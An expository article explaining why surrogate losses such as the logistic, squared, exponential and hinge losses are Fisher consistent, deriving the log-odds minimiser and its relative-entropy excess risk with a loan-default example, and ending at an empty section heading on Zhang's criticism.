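# Why the logistic loss recovers the log-odds: Fisher consistency of surrogate losses for classification

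## Classification, class probabilities and surrogate losses

A surrogate loss is a function that a training procedure minimises in place of a classifier's error rate. Logistic regression, support vector machines, boosting and most neural-network classifiers rely on one. The surrogate is smoother than a count of mistakes, but a low surrogate loss does not obviously imply a low error rate. Fisher consistency links the two in the ideal case of unlimited data and an unrestricted model. A loss is Fisher consistent if the function that minimises its average over the whole population gives the user's target, which may be the best possible classification rule or the exact probability of each class. The logistic loss gives both, because the score that minimises it at each input is the log-odds of the class probability.

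### Labels, scores and the lowest possible error

A lender wants to predict whether a borrower will default on a loan. The input x is what the lender knows about the borrower, such as income, loan size and past repayments. The label y is +1 if the borrower defaults and −1 if the borrower repays. Two borrowers with the same x can have different outcomes, so x determines only the probability of default, called the class probability, η(x) = P(y = +1 | x).

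A lender may never see the same x twice, in which case it can't find η(x) by counting. η(x) is a frequency in a hypothetical infinite population of applicants who share that x. The statistician Ronald Fisher (1922) described probability in general this way in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*.

A model outputs a score f(x), which can be any real number. A positive score predicts default and a negative one predicts repayment. The theory is the same whichever outcome a score of exactly 0 predicts. The error rate, or 0-1 risk, is the probability that the prediction is wrong for a new applicant.

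At a given x, predicting default is wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and predicting repayment is wrong with probability η(x). The best rule, called the Bayes classifier, therefore predicts default exactly when η(x) exceeds 1/2. Its error rate, the Bayes error, is the average of min(η(x), 1 − η(x)) over all inputs (Lugosi and Vayatis, 2004, *On the Bayes-Risk Consistency of Regularized Boosting Methods*). Suppose half of the applicants have a default probability of 0.05, three in ten have 0.2, and the remaining fifth have 0.7. The Bayes classifier predicts default only for the last group, and its error rate is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.145. Only better inputs could lower this error rate, since more past loans of the same kind would leave it unchanged.

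An error rate alone is therefore a poor measure of a classifier's quality. Lin (2001) points out in *A Note on Margin-based Loss Functions in Classification* that an error rate of 0.2 may be excellent when the classes overlap heavily and very poor when they hardly overlap. The excess over the Bayes error is more informative. In the example, a lender who predicts repayment for everybody has an error rate of 0.225, of which 0.08 is avoidable.

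### Why training avoids the error rate

Gradient descent cannot minimise the number of mistakes a classifier makes on past loans, although that is the obvious quantity to minimise. The margin, y·f(x), is the label times the score, and it is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. The 0-1 loss is a step function of the margin, equal to 1 below zero and 0 above. A small change in the model's weights usually flips no prediction, so the number of mistakes stays the same. Its gradient is zero wherever it exists, as He and Little (2023) observe in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem*.

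Other search methods face a harder obstacle, even for linear rules, which compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. If some linear rule classifies every past loan correctly, linear programming finds one quickly. If none does, minimising the number of mistakes is computationally hard. Höffgen, Simon and Van Horn (1994), in *Robust Trainability of Single Neurons*, proved that deciding whether some linear rule makes at most k mistakes is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their proof starts from the hitting set problem, which is the problem of finding the fewest elements that include at least one from every set in a given collection. From any such collection they built a labelled data set on which some linear rule makes at most k mistakes exactly when k elements suffice, so a fast method for minimising mistakes would also solve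 hitting set quickly. The same construction shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a number of mistakes within any constant factor of the minimum.

Hardness results concern the worst case, and exact solutions are feasible when the inputs have few dimensions. He and Little give an algorithm whose running time grows as N^(D+1) for N data points in D dimensions. With 150 points in three dimensions, it takes about 1.2 seconds at worst. For 10,000 loans with 30 features, N^(D+1) is 10^124. On small real data sets, their exact rule had better test accuracy than the standard approximate methods in most cases, so training a linear model with a surrogate loss can reduce its accuracy somewhat.

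Lugosi and Vayatis note that, with more flexible models, minimising the number of mistakes without restraint also leads to overfitting, because a rich enough class contains functions that fit every past loan but predict new ones badly. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, add that a suitable surrogate can help here too. For some very rich classes, it is possible to bound the error of the function with the lowest average surrogate loss, but not that of the function with the fewest mistakes.

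### Five surrogate losses

A surrogate replaces the step with a function φ of the margin. Training minimises the average of φ(y·f(x)) over the past loans. Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, compares five choices of φ, all used in practice. The last three columns give the loss for a clearly wrong score, an undecided score and a clearly right score.

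| Loss | φ(v), where v is the margin | Typical method | v = −2 | v = 0 | v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | (1 − v)² | Least-squares classification | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Modified squared | max(1 − v, 0)² | Variant of the support vector machine | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Hinge | max(1 − v, 0) | Support vector machine | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Exponential | e^(−v) | AdaBoost | 7.39 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−v)) | Logistic regression | 2.13 | 0.69 | 0.13 |

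All five losses are convex. If the score is also linear in the model's weights, the average loss is a convex function of those weights, so every local minimum is a global one. A neural network's score is not linear in its weights, so this guarantee no longer holds, and the only remaining benefit is a usable gradient.

The losses differ most at large positive and negative margins. Because y² = 1, the squared loss equals (y − f(x))², the squared error used in regression. It rises again once the margin passes 1, so a correct prediction with margin 3 has the same loss as a wrong one with margin −1. The modified version removes this increase. The exponential loss climbs steeply for badly wrong scores, reaching 148 at a margin of −5, where the logistic loss is about 5.

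Textbooks often introduce surrogates as upper bounds on the 0-1 loss. The logistic loss in the table is not quite an upper bound, since it is only 0.69 at a margin of 0, where the 0-1 loss is 1. Dividing it by ln 2 makes it an upper bound without changing the best score.

### Minimising one input at a time

The surrogate risk is the expected value of φ(y·f(x)) over the whole population. To see what minimises it, fix one input x. With probability η(x) the label is +1, the margin is f(x) and the loss is φ(f(x)). Otherwise the label is −1, the margin is −f(x) and the loss is φ(−f(x)). Writing η for η(x) and f for f(x), the expected loss at this input, or conditional risk, is

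C(η, f) = η φ(f) + (1 − η) φ(−f).

The surrogate risk is the average of this expression over the inputs. Both Zhang and Bartlett et al. build their theory on this decomposition.

If training can choose any function, the score at one x does not constrain the score at another. Training can therefore minimise the conditional risk separately at each x, which also minimises the average. The problem reduces to finding, for each η, the number f that minimises C(η, f).

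For the applicants with a default probability of 0.2, the conditional risk of a score f under the logistic loss is 0.2 ln(1 + e^(−f)) + 0.8 ln(1 + e^f). A score of 0 gives a risk of 0.693, a score of −1 gives 0.513 and a score of −2 gives 0.527. The risk is smallest at the log-odds, ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39.

If every applicant of some kind defaults, no finite score is best for the exponential and logistic losses, because a higher score always lowers them. Zhang therefore allows plus and minus infinity as scores.

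The split holds for every model, but not every model lets us choose the score at each x separately. In a linear model, changing the weights to suit one applicant also changes the scores of others.

### Two grades of Fisher consistency

Fisher introduced consistency in 1922 as a test for estimates of a parameter. A statistic passes if it equals the parameter when computed from the whole population instead of a sample. Statistics that pass can still differ in precision. In Fisher's own example, one can estimate the standard deviation of a normal population from either the average absolute deviation, suitably scaled, or the average squared deviation. Both formulas give the exact value on the whole population, but the first needs about 14 per cent more observations to be as precise as the second.

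Lin applied the test to classification, replacing the statistic with the function that minimises the population risk. The correct value of this function depends on what the user wants, and two choices matter here.

A loss is consistent for classification if its best score has the same sign as η(x) − 1/2 wherever η(x) differs from 1/2. The sign of the score then gives the Bayes classifier. A loss is consistent for probability estimation if η(x) can be calculated from its best score. The sign is enough for a lender who only wants to know the more likely outcome, but a lender who sets interest rates by risk, or rejects every loan with more than a 10 per cent chance of default, needs the probability. All five losses in the table are consistent for classification, and all except the hinge loss, whose best score is just +1 or −1, are also consistent for probability estimation.

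Lin gives a simple sufficient condition for the right sign. Let φ(v) be smaller than φ(−v) for every positive v, and let φ have a nonzero derivative at 0. Compare a score f with its mirror image −f:

C(η, f) − C(η, −f) = (2η − 1)(φ(f) − φ(−f)).

If η is above 1/2 and f is positive, the right-hand side is negative, so every negative score has a higher conditional risk than its positive counterpart. The minimum cannot be at 0 either, because the slope of the conditional risk there is (2η − 1)φ′(0), which is not zero. Any minimiser must therefore be positive, and the case of η below 1/2 is symmetric. The argument does not use convexity, which matters for computation but not for the sign of the minimiser.

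Some plausible losses are not Fisher consistent. *Consistency of Support Vector Machines and Other Regularized Kernel Classifiers* (Steinwart, 2005) discusses a hinge loss with unequal weights for the two classes, which practitioners sometimes recommend when one class is rare. For some class probabilities, the score that minimises the expected loss has the wrong sign, at least if the goal is to minimise the error rate.

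The word "calibrated" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Bartlett and colleagues call a loss "classification-calibrated" if, for every η other than 1/2, the lowest achievable conditional risk is strictly higher when the score is restricted to be zero or have the wrong sign. This is consistency for classification, in a form that also covers cases without a minimiser; Steinwart uses the word "admissible" for a similar condition. Forecasters and most machine-learning practitioners apply "calibrated" to probabilities that match observed frequencies. For example, among the loans to which a calibrated model gives a 0.2 chance of default, one fifth do default. The hinge loss is classification-calibrated, but its optimal scores don't provide probabilities that could be checked in this way. It is safer to call a loss "consistent for classification" and to keep "calibrated" for probabilities.

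### How the question arose

Two methods from the 1990s drew attention to the choice of loss. AdaBoost, a boosting algorithm by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, trains simple rules one after another, gives more weight each time to the examples that earlier rules got wrong, and combines the rules in a weighted vote. The support vector machine minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on complicated functions. Both methods did well in practice even though neither minimised the number of mistakes.

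The leading explanation was that both methods tend to increase the margins of the training examples, and that large margins yield bounds on the error for new examples. Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, tested this experimentally and concluded that the explanation was incomplete. His algorithm arc-gv, which is designed to maximize the minimum margin, produced higher margins than AdaBoost but did worse on test data in almost every case. *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity* (Reyzin and Schapire, 2006) recounts this result, and its title suggests a possible defense of the margin theory, since the accuracy gained from higher margins can be lost if the classifier is also more complex.

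Zhang raised a different objection to the margin account, which would hold even if the margin bounds were tight. A classifier can fall short because its training objective or model class leads to the wrong function, which Zhang calls approximation error, or because the sample is finite, which Zhang calls estimation error. The margin account does not separate the two, and it gives no way to determine how the choice of loss affects the result or how close the result comes to the Bayes classifier. Lin similarly objected to the usual defence of surrogates as upper bounds, because minimising an upper bound is not the same as minimising the function beneath it, especially when the bound is loose.

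*Additive Logistic Regression* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2000) had already given a more statistical account of boosting, based on additive modelling and maximum likelihood. It showed that AdaBoost lowers the exponential loss step by step, and that using the logistic loss instead gives a similar procedure. There was already a reason to expect logistic regression to classify well, since maximum likelihood under a correct model recovers the class probabilities and therefore the Bayes classifier. But this reason doesn't apply to the support vector machine, which has no such likelihood behind it, and Zhang remarked that there was no practical evidence that logistic regression classified better. A more general explanation was therefore needed for why surrogate losses work.

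Several people reached that conclusion within about a year. Zhang submitted his paper in September 2001, Lin's technical report is dated October 2001, Lugosi and Vayatis submitted theirs that December, and Steinwart followed in September 2002. In *Three Papers on Boosting* (2004), Koltchinskii and Yu credit Breiman with asking whether AdaBoost is consistent, meaning whether its error rate approaches the Bayes error as the data grow. Breiman settled the infinite-data case for AdaBoost with large enough trees in *Population theory for boosting ensembles* (2004).

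With finite samples, these methods needed some form of regularization. Jiang (2004), in *Process Consistency for AdaBoost*, showed that AdaBoost produces a consistent predictor at some point during its run, although running it forever can be suboptimal. Lugosi and Vayatis capped the total weight of the combined rules and let the cap grow slowly with the sample size. Bartlett and Traskin (2006), in *AdaBoost is Consistent*, proved that AdaBoost is consistent when its stopping time is tied to the sample size. For support vector machines and related methods, Steinwart showed that the error rate can approach the Bayes error under every distribution only if the loss gives the right sign. For continuous losses, this condition is also sufficient, given a rich enough class of functions and a suitable penalty.

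Zhang studied the loss itself, treating minimising a convex surrogate as a way to estimate the class probability. Each loss has its own measure of the distance between the estimated and true probabilities. Maximum likelihood, with the logistic loss, is one of many cases of this approach.

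## Why the logistic loss is minimised at the log-odds

For an unrestricted model, it is enough to minimise the conditional risk at a single input x. Under the logistic loss, this risk is

C(η, f) = η ln(1 + e^(−f)) + (1 − η) ln(1 + e^f).

The sigmoid in this formula comes from minimising the logistic loss. We do not need to assume that the class probability follows a sigmoid, or any other particular curve, as x varies.

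### The derivation

Since 1 + e^(−f) equals e^(−f)(1 + e^f), the first logarithm is ln(1 + e^f) − f. Substituting this and collecting terms gives a shorter form:

C(η, f) = ln(1 + e^f) − ηf.

The derivative of ln(1 + e^f) is e^f/(1 + e^f), which is the sigmoid σ(f). The slope of the conditional risk is therefore

dC/df = σ(f) − η,

and it is zero exactly when σ(f) = η. Writing this condition as e^f = η(1 + e^f) and solving for f gives e^f = η/(1 − η), so the best score is

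f* = ln(η/(1 − η)).

The second derivative of the conditional risk with respect to f is σ(f)(1 − σ(f)), which is positive at every finite score. The conditional risk is therefore strictly convex in f and has at most one minimiser. For any η strictly between 0 and 1, the log-odds is the only minimiser.

At the minimum, the slopes contributed by borrowers who default and borrowers who repay cancel. Each defaulter contributes σ(f) − 1, which is negative because raising the score lowers the loss on a defaulter, and each repayer contributes σ(f), which is positive because it raises the loss on a repayer. If 80 per cent of a group default, then f* = ln 4 ≈ 1.386 and σ(f*) = 0.8, so each defaulter contributes −0.2 and each repayer contributes 0.8. Weighted by their shares of the group, these contributions are 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.16 and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which sum to zero.

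The same calculation works on a sample if several cases share an input, with the sample fraction in place of η. Miller, Goodman and Smyth (1993), in *On Loss Functions Which Minimize to Conditional Expected Values and Posterior Probabilities*, use the example of 100 patients with the same symptom, 90 of whom have a disease. The best score for these patients under the logistic loss is ln 9, or about 2.20, and its sigmoid is 0.9.

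The best score is −∞ when η = 0 and +∞ when η = 1. With η = 1, the conditional risk is 0.0067 at a score of 5 and 0.000045 at a score of 10, and it never reaches zero. The implied probabilities still converge, because the sigmoid of a growing score approaches 1. This is one reason to study the convergence of the probabilities that a sequence of scores implies, as *Convex Risk Minimization and Conditional Probability Estimation* (2015) does in its theorems.

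### The loss that remains, and the loss in excess of it

At the best score, ln(1 + e^f) equals −ln(1 − η), and the conditional risk becomes

H(η) = −η ln η − (1 − η) ln(1 − η).

The lowest possible expected loss at an input is the binary entropy of η, which measures how unpredictable the label is. It is 0 when η is 0 or 1 and peaks at ln 2, about 0.693, when the classes are equally likely.

For the lender's three groups of applicants, with default probabilities of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.7, the best scores are −2.94, −1.39 and 0.85, and the entropies are 0.199, 0.500 and 0.611. The average entropy, weighted by group size, is 0.372, which is the average logistic loss even when the model predicts every default probability exactly. Predicting the overall default rate of 0.225 for every applicant gives an average loss of 0.533.

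To see what the difference of 0.161 measures, write q = σ(f) for the probability that a score implies. The logistic loss is −ln q when the borrower defaults and −ln(1 − q) when the borrower repays. Subtracting the entropy from the conditional risk gives

C(η, f) − H(η) = η ln(η/q) + (1 − η) ln((1 − η)/(1 − q)) = KL(η‖q).

The right-hand side is the relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, between the true probability η and the implied probability q. It is zero when q = η and positive otherwise. This confirms, without differentiating with respect to f, that the log-odds is the unique best score. Unlike a distance, relative entropy isn't symmetric: KL(0.8‖0.5) is 0.193 and KL(0.5‖0.8) is 0.223.

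The excess surrogate risk of any model is the relative entropy between η(x) and σ(f(x)), averaged over inputs. A lender can't compute this average from past loans, because it depends on the entropy of η(x), and η is unknown. But that entropy is the same for every model on the same population, so it cancels when the lender compares two models. The model with the lower surrogate risk has probabilities closer to the truth, as measured by average relative entropy.

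The table works through the case η = 0.8. Its last column gives a lower bound on the excess that the next paragraphs derive.

| Score f | Implied probability σ(f) | Conditional risk | Excess | 2(η − σ(f))² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.113 | 0.613 | 0.564 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.193 | 0.180 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.513 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| 1.386 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.527 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
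| 3 | 0.953 | 0.649 | 0.148 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 1.007 | 0.506 | 0.075 |

A score of 3 predicts the more likely class, and its error rate of 0.2 is the lowest possible for this group. But its excess of 0.148 is not far below that of a score of 0, which favours neither class. The excess comes entirely from overconfidence, because the score implies a default probability of 95 per cent when the true probability is 80 per cent. A loss that depended only on the predicted class would be the same for scores of 1, 3 and 5.

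Relative entropy is an awkward unit, and most users would rather know how far the probabilities are from the truth. Zhang obtains a bound from a Taylor expansion of the entropy. The second derivative of H at a probability t is −1/(t(1 − t)), so for some t between η and q,

KL(η‖q) = (η − q)²/(2t(1 − t)) ≥ 2(η − q)².

The inequality holds because t(1 − t) is never more than 1/4. It is the two-outcome case of Pinsker's inequality. Averaged over the population, it bounds the mean squared error of the implied probabilities by half the excess surrogate risk. If a model in the lender's population has an average loss of 0.40, its excess surrogate risk is 0.028, so the root-mean-square error of its default probabilities is at most 0.12.

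The bound is close when the probabilities are near 1/2 and loose when they are near 0 or 1. Predicting 0.509 when the true probability is 0.5 raises the expected logistic loss by 0.00016. Predicting 0.001 when the true probability is 0.01 is also off by 0.009, but it raises the expected loss by 0.014, almost ninety times as much, because the logistic loss is sensitive to ratios of small probabilities as well as to differences.

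Zhang regards this sensitivity as a weakness and illustrates it with a coin that lands heads with probability 0.999. One model puts the probability of heads at 1 and another puts it at 0.1. The first is better for predicting the next toss, but its relative entropy from the truth is infinite, against 2.29 for the second. Once tails has come up, maximum likelihood can never select the better predictor. How serious this is depends on the use. A lender who only sorts applicants into likely defaulters and likely repayers would agree with Zhang. A lender who sets interest rates has more reason to want a severe penalty, since using a model that gives a borrower no chance of default would mean pricing the loan as riskless.

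### Zhang's theorem for differentiable losses

The pattern just described, in which excess loss is a distance between two probabilities, is not special to the logarithm. Zhang's Theorem 2.2 extends it to other convex losses, using a notion of distance called the Bregman divergence. For a differentiable convex function g, the Bregman divergence is

d_g(a, b) = g(b) − g(a) − g′(a)(b − a).

This is the height of g at b above the tangent to g at a. It is never negative, because a convex function lies above its tangents. For g(t) = t² it is the squared distance (b − a)². For a concave function the tangent lies above the curve, so Zhang reverses the sign to keep the divergence non-negative.

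The theorem has two parts. If φ is differentiable, the excess conditional risk of a score f is

η d_φ(f*, f) + (1 − η) d_φ(−f*, −f),

where f* is now the best score for η under φ. To obtain this, subtract the conditional risk at f* from the one at f, then use the fact that the slope of the conditional risk is zero at f* to add the two tangent terms at no cost. The result compares scores with scores.

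The other part compares probabilities with probabilities, and it needs a further condition: the map from η to its best score, called the link function, must also be differentiable. Let C*(η) be the lowest conditional risk at η, which for the logistic loss is the entropy. If f is the best score for some probability q, then

C(η, f) − C*(η) = d_C*(q, η).

For a fixed score f, the conditional risk is φ(−f) + η(φ(f) − φ(−f)), a straight line in the true probability η. C*(η) is the height of the lowest such line at η, so C* is a concave curve with all the lines on or above it. The line for f touches the curve at q, the probability at which f minimises the conditional risk, and is tangent to the curve there if the curve is smooth at q. At any other η the line is above the curve, and the gap between them is both the excess conditional risk and the Bregman divergence.

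For the logistic loss, a score of 3 gives the line 3.049 − 3η, which touches the entropy curve at η = 0.953. At η = 0.8 the line has height 0.649 and the curve 0.500, which gives the excess of 0.148 in the table.

If the link function is invertible, every score in its range implies one probability, and the excess surrogate risk is the average divergence between the implied and true probabilities. Minimising such a loss therefore estimates η(x) by making this average divergence as small as possible. The hinge loss does not meet the conditions because it has a kink at a margin of 1 and its best score jumps as η passes 1/2.

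Later work separates the theorem's two parts, a proper loss and a link function. A loss on a stated probability q is proper if its expected value is lowest when q is the true probability, and strictly proper if it is lowest only there. The logistic loss combines the log loss, which is strictly proper and takes the values −ln q and −ln(1 − q) for the two classes, with the log-odds link. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, show that the Bregman identity holds for any proper loss combined with an invertible link, including losses that, unlike Zhang's, treat the two classes differently.

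Their analysis also shows that, under mild smoothness conditions, the slope of the conditional risk with respect to the score is always (q − η) times a non-negative factor that depends on q. Pairing the log loss with the log-odds is distinctive because this factor is 1. Differentiating the loss contributes 1/(q(1 − q)), which cancels the q(1 − q) from differentiating the sigmoid, so the slope is σ(f) − η, as derived above. Other pairings can have the same minimiser in terms of probability but produce much smaller or larger gradients during gradient descent.

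The Bregman argument also works for more than two classes. *Is Softmax Loss All You Need?* (2026) applies it to vectors of class probabilities, again minimising the loss at each input separately, and finds a unique minimum at the true vector.

### Who proved what

The log-odds result is older than Zhang's paper, and Zhang did not present it as new. If the probability of default is σ(f(x)), the probability of the label y that a lender observes is σ(y·f(x)), and its negative logarithm is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y·f(x))). Minimising the logistic loss is therefore maximum likelihood, whose consistency under a correct model Zhang calls well known. He lists the best score for each of his five losses, including the log-odds for the logistic loss, which he does not derive. He also remarks that relative entropy is unsurprising as the distance here, because every maximum-likelihood method has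 it.

Research on forecasting had already reached a similar result. Under a proper loss, a forecaster who believes there is a 60 per cent chance of rain has no incentive to say anything else. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, trace the theory of such losses to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966 and Savage in 1971. As Reid and Williamson state Savage's theorem, a loss on stated probabilities is proper exactly when its lowest conditional risk is a concave function of η and the risk of stating q is the tangent to that function at q. The same tangent picture underlies Theorem 2.2, which concerns scores instead of stated probabilities. Zhang's reference list does not include Savage.

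Neural-network researchers proved the probability version for the log loss, which they call cross-entropy, about a decade before Zhang. Hampshire and Pearlmutter's *Equivalence Proofs for Multi-Layer Perceptron Classifiers and the Bayesian Discriminant Function* (1990) considers losses that depend only on the gap between a network's output and a target of 0 or 1, and derives a condition on the loss's derivative under which the best output is the class probability. Cross-entropy and squared error both satisfy this condition, but no other power of the gap does. Other powers give outputs biased towards or away from certainty.

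Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, credit Hampshire and Pearlmutter and give a shorter proof. When the classes overlap, an output far from 0 and 1 can be exactly right. Richard and Lippmann explain that this mattered to practitioners, who often took such an output as a sign that the network needed more training. Two years later Miller and colleagues found a necessary and sufficient condition for a loss to have its minimum at the true probability. They showed that the values of such a loss for a target of 0 determine the rest of it, up to a term that does not affect the minimum.

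These results all concern outputs between 0 and 1. A change of variable is enough to extend them to the logistic loss on an unrestricted score f, because q = σ(f) exactly when f is the log-odds of q.

In their 2000 paper on boosting, Friedman and colleagues prove that half the log-odds minimises the expected exponential loss (Lemma 1). As above, they fix x and set a derivative to zero. They add that the expected log-likelihood has the same optimum, because it is highest at the true probabilities. They write the probability as e^F/(e^F + e^(−F)), so their score F is half the usual one and the logistic loss becomes ln(1 + e^(−2yF)). Setting f = 2F turns half the log-odds into the log-odds. The logistic result was therefore in print, on a different scale, before Zhang submitted his paper.

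Zhang's contribution was to treat convex functions of the margin in general, without requiring a likelihood, a parametric model or a loss already stated in terms of probabilities. A companion result to Theorem 2.2 relates the excess surrogate risk to the error rate. Zhang is therefore a reasonable citation for the framework, but not for the discovery that the logistic loss recovers the log-odds.

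The phrase "Fisher consistency" does not occur in Zhang's paper either. In this setting it comes from Lin, who used it for the weaker property that the best score has the right sign. Buja and colleagues use it for recovery of the probability itself and note that Lin's usage differs. *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* (2018) treats "proper" and "Fisher-consistent" as synonyms. Readers therefore have to check whether an author using the phrase means recovery of the sign or of the probability.

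### What the result assumes

The log-odds function minimises the surrogate risk over the whole population, among all measurable functions. Measurability ensures that the averages are well defined, and it excludes no function that a computer could evaluate. The minimiser is unique except on inputs of total probability zero, because changing the scores there leaves the average loss unchanged.

The identity between excess risk and average relative entropy holds for every function f because it follows from algebra at each input. The bound on the mean squared error of the probabilities also holds for every f. A rich class of functions is needed only to bring the excess risk down to zero, and the class is rich enough if it contains the log-odds function or functions arbitrarily close to it in surrogate risk. A linear model recovers the class probabilities if the true log-odds is linear in the model's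 inputs. Miller and colleagues call a model "sufficiently powerful" when some setting of its parameters gives the true probability at every input.

The assumption that the loss is averaged over the whole population is harder to drop. Suppose a lender has one past loan for each value of x and lets training choose any function. The fraction of defaults at each observed x is then either 0 or 1, so the score that minimises the loss there is −∞ or +∞, whatever the true probability. The derivation still holds, but it gives the log-odds of the sample fraction instead of the log-odds of η(x).

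Hampshire and Pearlmutter deal with this difficulty by assuming that the input space divides into finitely many regions within which the distribution of each class is essentially constant. With enough data, every region that matters contains many cases, and the fraction of defaults in it approaches the class probability. They acknowledge that some problems violate this assumption, such as telling land from sea along a fractal coastline, where no finite division is fine enough near the shore.

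## What the scores of other losses say about the class probability

The log-odds is the best score only for the logistic loss. The best scores for other losses can be found the same way, by fixing an input and setting the slope of the conditional risk to zero. For four of the five losses that Zhang compares, inverting the formula for the best score turns a model's scores into probabilities. This fails for the hinge loss because its best score is the same for a class probability of 0.6 as for one of 0.99.

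### Best scores for the squared, exponential and hinge losses

The slope of the conditional risk ηφ(f) + (1 − η)φ(−f) with respect to f is ηφ′(f) − (1 − η)φ′(−f). The best score therefore satisfies

ηφ′(f) = (1 − η)φ′(−f).

If the loss is convex, any score that satisfies this condition is a minimiser.

For the squared loss, φ′(v) = −2(1 − v), so the condition becomes η(1 − f) = (1 − η)(1 + f). The ηf terms cancel, which leaves f* = 2η − 1. This is the average label, since the label is +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise, and the average minimises expected squared error.

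The modified squared loss has the same slope as the squared loss at every margin up to 1, so its best score is also 2η − 1. A score above 1 is optimal only when η = 1, and then every score of at least 1 is equally good.

For the exponential loss, φ′(v) = −e^(−v), and the condition becomes ηe^(−f) = (1 − η)e^f. Rearranging gives e^(2f) = η/(1 − η), so the best score is half the log-odds.

The hinge loss has a kink at a margin of 1, where it has no single slope, so it is easier to look at its conditional risk directly. For scores between −1 and 1, the risk is

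η(1 − f) + (1 − η)(1 + f) = 1 − (2η − 1)f.

If η is above 1/2, this line falls as the score rises. Beyond a score of 1, positive cases add no loss and the risk is (1 − η)(1 + f), which rises unless η = 1. The best score is therefore 1, and by symmetry it is −1 when η is below 1/2, so in both cases it equals sign(2η − 1). At η = 1/2 the line is flat, and every score from −1 to 1 is equally good.

| Loss | Best score | η = 0.6 | η = 0.8 | η = 0.99 | Probability implied by score f |
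|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 2η − 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.98 | (1 + f)/2 |
| Modified squared | 2η − 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.98 | (1 + f)/2 |
| Exponential | ½ ln(η/(1 − η)) | 0.20 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 1/(1 + e^(−2f)) |
| Logistic | ln(η/(1 − η)) | 0.41 | 1.39 | 4.60 | 1/(1 + e^(−f)) |
| Hinge | sign(2η − 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |

The hinge loss is consistent for classification because its best score always gives the more likely class, but that score doesn't show how likely the class is. The lender's three groups of applicants, with default probabilities of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.7, would get scores of −1, −1 and 1. A lender who rejects anyone with more than a 10 per cent chance of default should accept the first group and reject the second, but could not distinguish them by their scores.

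Zhang adds that this clustering is strongest where the classes overlap. Raising the score from 1 to 3 increases the conditional risk by 0.8 when η = 0.6 but by only 0.02 when η = 0.99. A support vector machine can therefore give large scores to near-certain cases with little increase in risk, but uncertain cases need a score close to 1 or −1 to keep the risk low. He concludes that its output gives no reliable information about confidence.

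### Proper losses joined to a link

Proper losses take a probability as input, but most models output a score. Reid and Williamson therefore study composite losses, which convert the score into a probability q with an inverse link ψ⁻¹ and then apply a loss to q. If the loss on q is proper, the composite loss is called proper too.

Solving the first-order condition for η shows which link belongs to a margin loss:

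ψ⁻¹(f) = φ′(−f)/(φ′(f) + φ′(−f)).

Reid and Williamson prove that a differentiable margin loss is a proper composite loss exactly when its link satisfies this formula. The loss therefore determines how scores must be converted into probabilities. If 80 per cent of a group default, the best score under the exponential loss is 0.69, but the ordinary sigmoid would convert that score into a probability of 0.67, an error that more data would not correct.

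The formula also lets us write each margin loss as a proper loss in q. The exponential loss becomes √((1 − q)/q) when the label is positive and √(q/(1 − q)) when it is negative. The squared loss becomes 4(1 − q)² for a positive label and 4q² for a negative one, which is four times the Brier score, a standard measure of probability forecasts. For the squared loss, the conversion (1 + f)/2 gives a valid probability only when the score f is between −1 and 1, so Zhang truncates it to 0 below that range and to 1 above it.

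A link has to be invertible, and this is where the hinge loss fails. Away from its kink, its slope is −1 below a margin of 1 and 0 above, so the formula gives 1/2 for every score between −1 and 1, and 0 or 1 for scores outside. To see how the information disappears, Reid and Williamson smooth out the kink with the loss

φ(v) = ln(1 + e^(α(1 − v)))/α,

which approaches the hinge loss as α grows (their text has α shrinking to 0, which appears to be a slip). This loss is a proper composite loss for every finite α. With α = 10, the best scores for class probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.99 are 0.93, 1.11 and 1.46. With α = 100 they are 0.993, 1.011 and 1.046. In principle they still determine the probability, but a model would have to fit its scores ever more precisely for anyone to recover it.

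Strict properness also matters to users who only make yes-or-no decisions. Consistency for classification concerns one threshold, a class probability of 1/2. Reid and Williamson extend the definition to any threshold c, requiring the best output to fall on the same side of c as η. They prove that a loss on probabilities has this property at every threshold between 0 and 1 if and only if it is strictly proper. A lender with a 10 per cent limit needs the property only at 0.1, but needs it at every threshold if the limit may change later.

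Proper losses differ in how much weight they give to each threshold. By a theorem of Schervish, which Reid and Williamson restate, every proper loss that charges nothing for a perfect prediction is a weighted sum of simple losses, one for each threshold, that penalise only decisions on the wrong side. The weight at threshold c is w(c) = −C*″(c), the curvature of the lowest conditional risk with its sign reversed:

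| Loss | w(c) | c = 0.5 | c = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Logistic | 1/(c(1 − c)) | 4 | 101 |
| Exponential | ½(c(1 − c))^(−3/2) | 4 | 508 |

If the stated probability is off by a small amount δ, the expected loss rises by about ½w(η)δ², where w is the same weight. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a paper on forecasting tournaments, derives this from a Taylor expansion. The squared loss penalises a given error equally for every η, while the logistic loss and especially the exponential loss penalise it more when η is near 0 or 1.

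### Zhang's criticism of the logistic loss

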